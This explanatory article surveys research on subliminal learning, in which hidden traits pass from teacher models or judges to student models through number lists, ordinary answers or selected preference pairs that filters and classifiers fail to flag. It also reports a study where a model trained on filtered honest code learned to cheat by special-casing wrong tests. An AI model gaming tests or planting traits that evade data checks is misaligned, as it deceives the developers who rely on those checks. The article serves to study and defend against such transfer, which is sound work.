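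### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Repetition is at least visible to anyone who reads several examples together. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described a fault that readers can't see at all. They found that one model, the teacher, could pass a trait to another, the student, through data that had nothing to do with the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

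1. The teacher receives a hidden instruction saying, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. It continues 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. A program removes any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on these lists without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on lists from a model with no such instruction.

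Cloud and colleagues also used code and written-out reasoning as training data, and transferred harmful behaviour as well as a love of animals.

The effect can be large. When the trait was a preference for Donald Trump, the student built on Qwen2.5 7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect is erratic. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that loved those animals, and Mistral's Ministral 8B hardly changed in any of the tests. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers.

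Looking for the trait in the data mostly fails. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from such datasets and had it propose, over many rounds, the instruction that might have produced them. In 20 attempts across four animals, it never named the right one.

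Filtering with a judge can fail on ordinary text too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model with a favourite country, religion or politician answered everyday instructions. A judge that knew the favourite removed every answer in which it saw even a subtle sign of it, but students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Researchers who later examined the data found faint clues in it, which people and judges could often spot. The filter may have failed because it was too lenient, but that can't explain why filtering failed on the numbers.

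### How much the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found transfer only when the teacher and student started from the same model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. The teacher's instruction shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift because it makes the numbers easier to predict. Part of this direction is specific to each model.

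In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition by changing one thing at a time in Pythia, a family of small models. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
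| Same initial weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

For students that train on the teacher's text, a shared starting model isn't strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. When students instead learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

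Researchers have also disagreed about which training methods allow transfer. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines its size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA was responsible. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the rate, the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

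With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also picked up the preference strongly. A trial run on a small sample could therefore miss a trait that the full dataset would transmit.

Researchers gave all these teachers their traits on purpose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the experiments to models that also process images, cautions that naturally occurring biases may transfer differently.

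### Judges that pass on a trait by choosing

A judge writes none of the training data, but its choices can have a similar effect. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model acted as the judge and gave each list

score = log p(list | "you love cats") − log p(list | neutral instruction)

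where p is the probability that the judge gives to the list under each instruction. The highest-scoring list became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. DPO on these pairs raised the first model's preference for cats by 5.47 points compared with a control, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.87 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen lists raised it by only 0.90 points, so simple filtering seems less risky than building preference pairs. This judge is also unusual. Preference leakage can occur with ordinary written verdicts, whereas Magistrali and colleagues' main results depend on access to the judge's probabilities and on subtracting the neutral ones.

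The same kind of score can plant a behaviour in existing data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) applied it to preference datasets and kept the pairs that best fitted an instruction such as "respond in Spanish". The dataset contained no Spanish, yet a model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The effect carried over to other model families, so it doesn't depend on a shared starting model.

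Their explanation is that almost every example pushes a model slightly towards or away from any given behaviour. Suppose the pushes vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, and selection shifts their average from 0 to 0.05. Nobody could detect that shift in a single example. But over 10,000 examples it adds up to 500, while the random variation typically adds up to about 100.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, without subtracting a neutral judge's score. The student picked up the judge's hidden preference for one animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and a mid-sized one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

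### Cheating learned from honest answers

A reader can't see the teacher's trait in a list of numbers. The next case is closer to everyday filtering because the warning signs are in plain words, but the filter doesn't check the part that contains them.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing special code for the wrong case. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers generated ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and had a judge model remove any remaining cheats. Azarbal then checked the data by hand and found two or three cheats the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

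GPT-4o-mini was trained on honest solutions produced under a prompt that encouraged cheating, but the prompt was left out of the training data. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before. When the prompt was kept in the training data, cheating fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that comes before each solution. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning discussed adding a condition to get around this test, but its program was correct. A filter that checks only the program accepts this example, and training then reinforces the reasoning about cheating along with the correct code.

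To see whether the effect was subliminal, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often before training. But every model cheated more than when it was trained on the same data with the original prompt kept in. They concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, though some subliminal transfer may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini. The later finding that subliminal learning can cross between models weakens this control slightly, but the responses' explicit discussion of passing tests is still the simpler explanation.

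One reader of the post also suggested that filtering had left only problems where cheating was unnatural. Azarbal answered that picking from ten responses had often kept the problems where cheating came naturally. Another reader objected to the claim that honest data without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest data with it, since the two differ in more than honesty. The judge's mistakes probably don't explain the result, because it first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this kind of task, and they don't think it is why leading models cheat today.

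### Remedies and the evidence for them

A content filter can remove only faults visible in the part of an example it reads. Honest answers to coding problems can be 100% pure by the filter's definition and still teach a model to cheat. A developer therefore also needs to know which model wrote the data and under what prompt. One commenter on Azarbal's post suggested treating all data written under a prompt that encourages bad behaviour as contaminated, even after filtering.

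One remedy is to generate the training data with a different model from the one being trained. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this directly. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions, and students were trained on the answers. When the student was built on the same model as the teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its letter counting improved by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting could raise it to 80.9%. Kim and Choi's results suggest choosing the judge from another family as well. But changing models won't help with reasoning that openly discusses cheating, or with the kind of selection that Aden-Ali and colleagues studied.

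**Inspecting the reasoning as well as the answer** is the obvious response to Azarbal and colleagues' result, but it is still only a proposal. Commenters suggested training on the answers alone, or choosing responses whose reasoning never mentions the tests, but the discussion reports no results for either idea. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Later work by Azarbal uses the effect in the opposite direction, by having the model write responses under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour and then training it on them under a more permissive one.

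SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for an instruction that would make the entire dataset more probable. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt. The model then puts the soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the wordings that best predict a sample of the data. It named the teacher model's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. For the cat dataset, it produced an instruction about an assistant "with a profound love for cats". SALVE also recovered the traits behind subsets that other researchers' method had selected from a real preference dataset to produce flattery or harmful behaviour. Sometimes it finds a trait that the student doesn't acquire in training, so a positive result needs further tests and doesn't prove that the data will affect the student.

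**Test the trained model.** This is how all these studies found the effects in the first place. The developer trains one model on the selected data and another on comparable data from a neutral source, then asks both about subjects that the data doesn't cover. Several details can hide a problem:

- The test model needs the same training method and amount of data as the final one, because both can decide whether a trait transfers.
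- The system prompt matters. One of Nief and colleagues' students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.
- Direct questions can miss most of the effect. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers.
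- The model may acquire a related trait instead of the expected one, which *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that a test for a single trait can overlook.

Strange answers are also worth following up. In van der Weijden and colleagues' animal tests, about half of the affected Qwen students' replies were no longer proper one-word answers, compared with about 1% of the control's. No list of questions covers every possible trait, so a developer could run SALVE first and use the instructions it finds to choose the questions.
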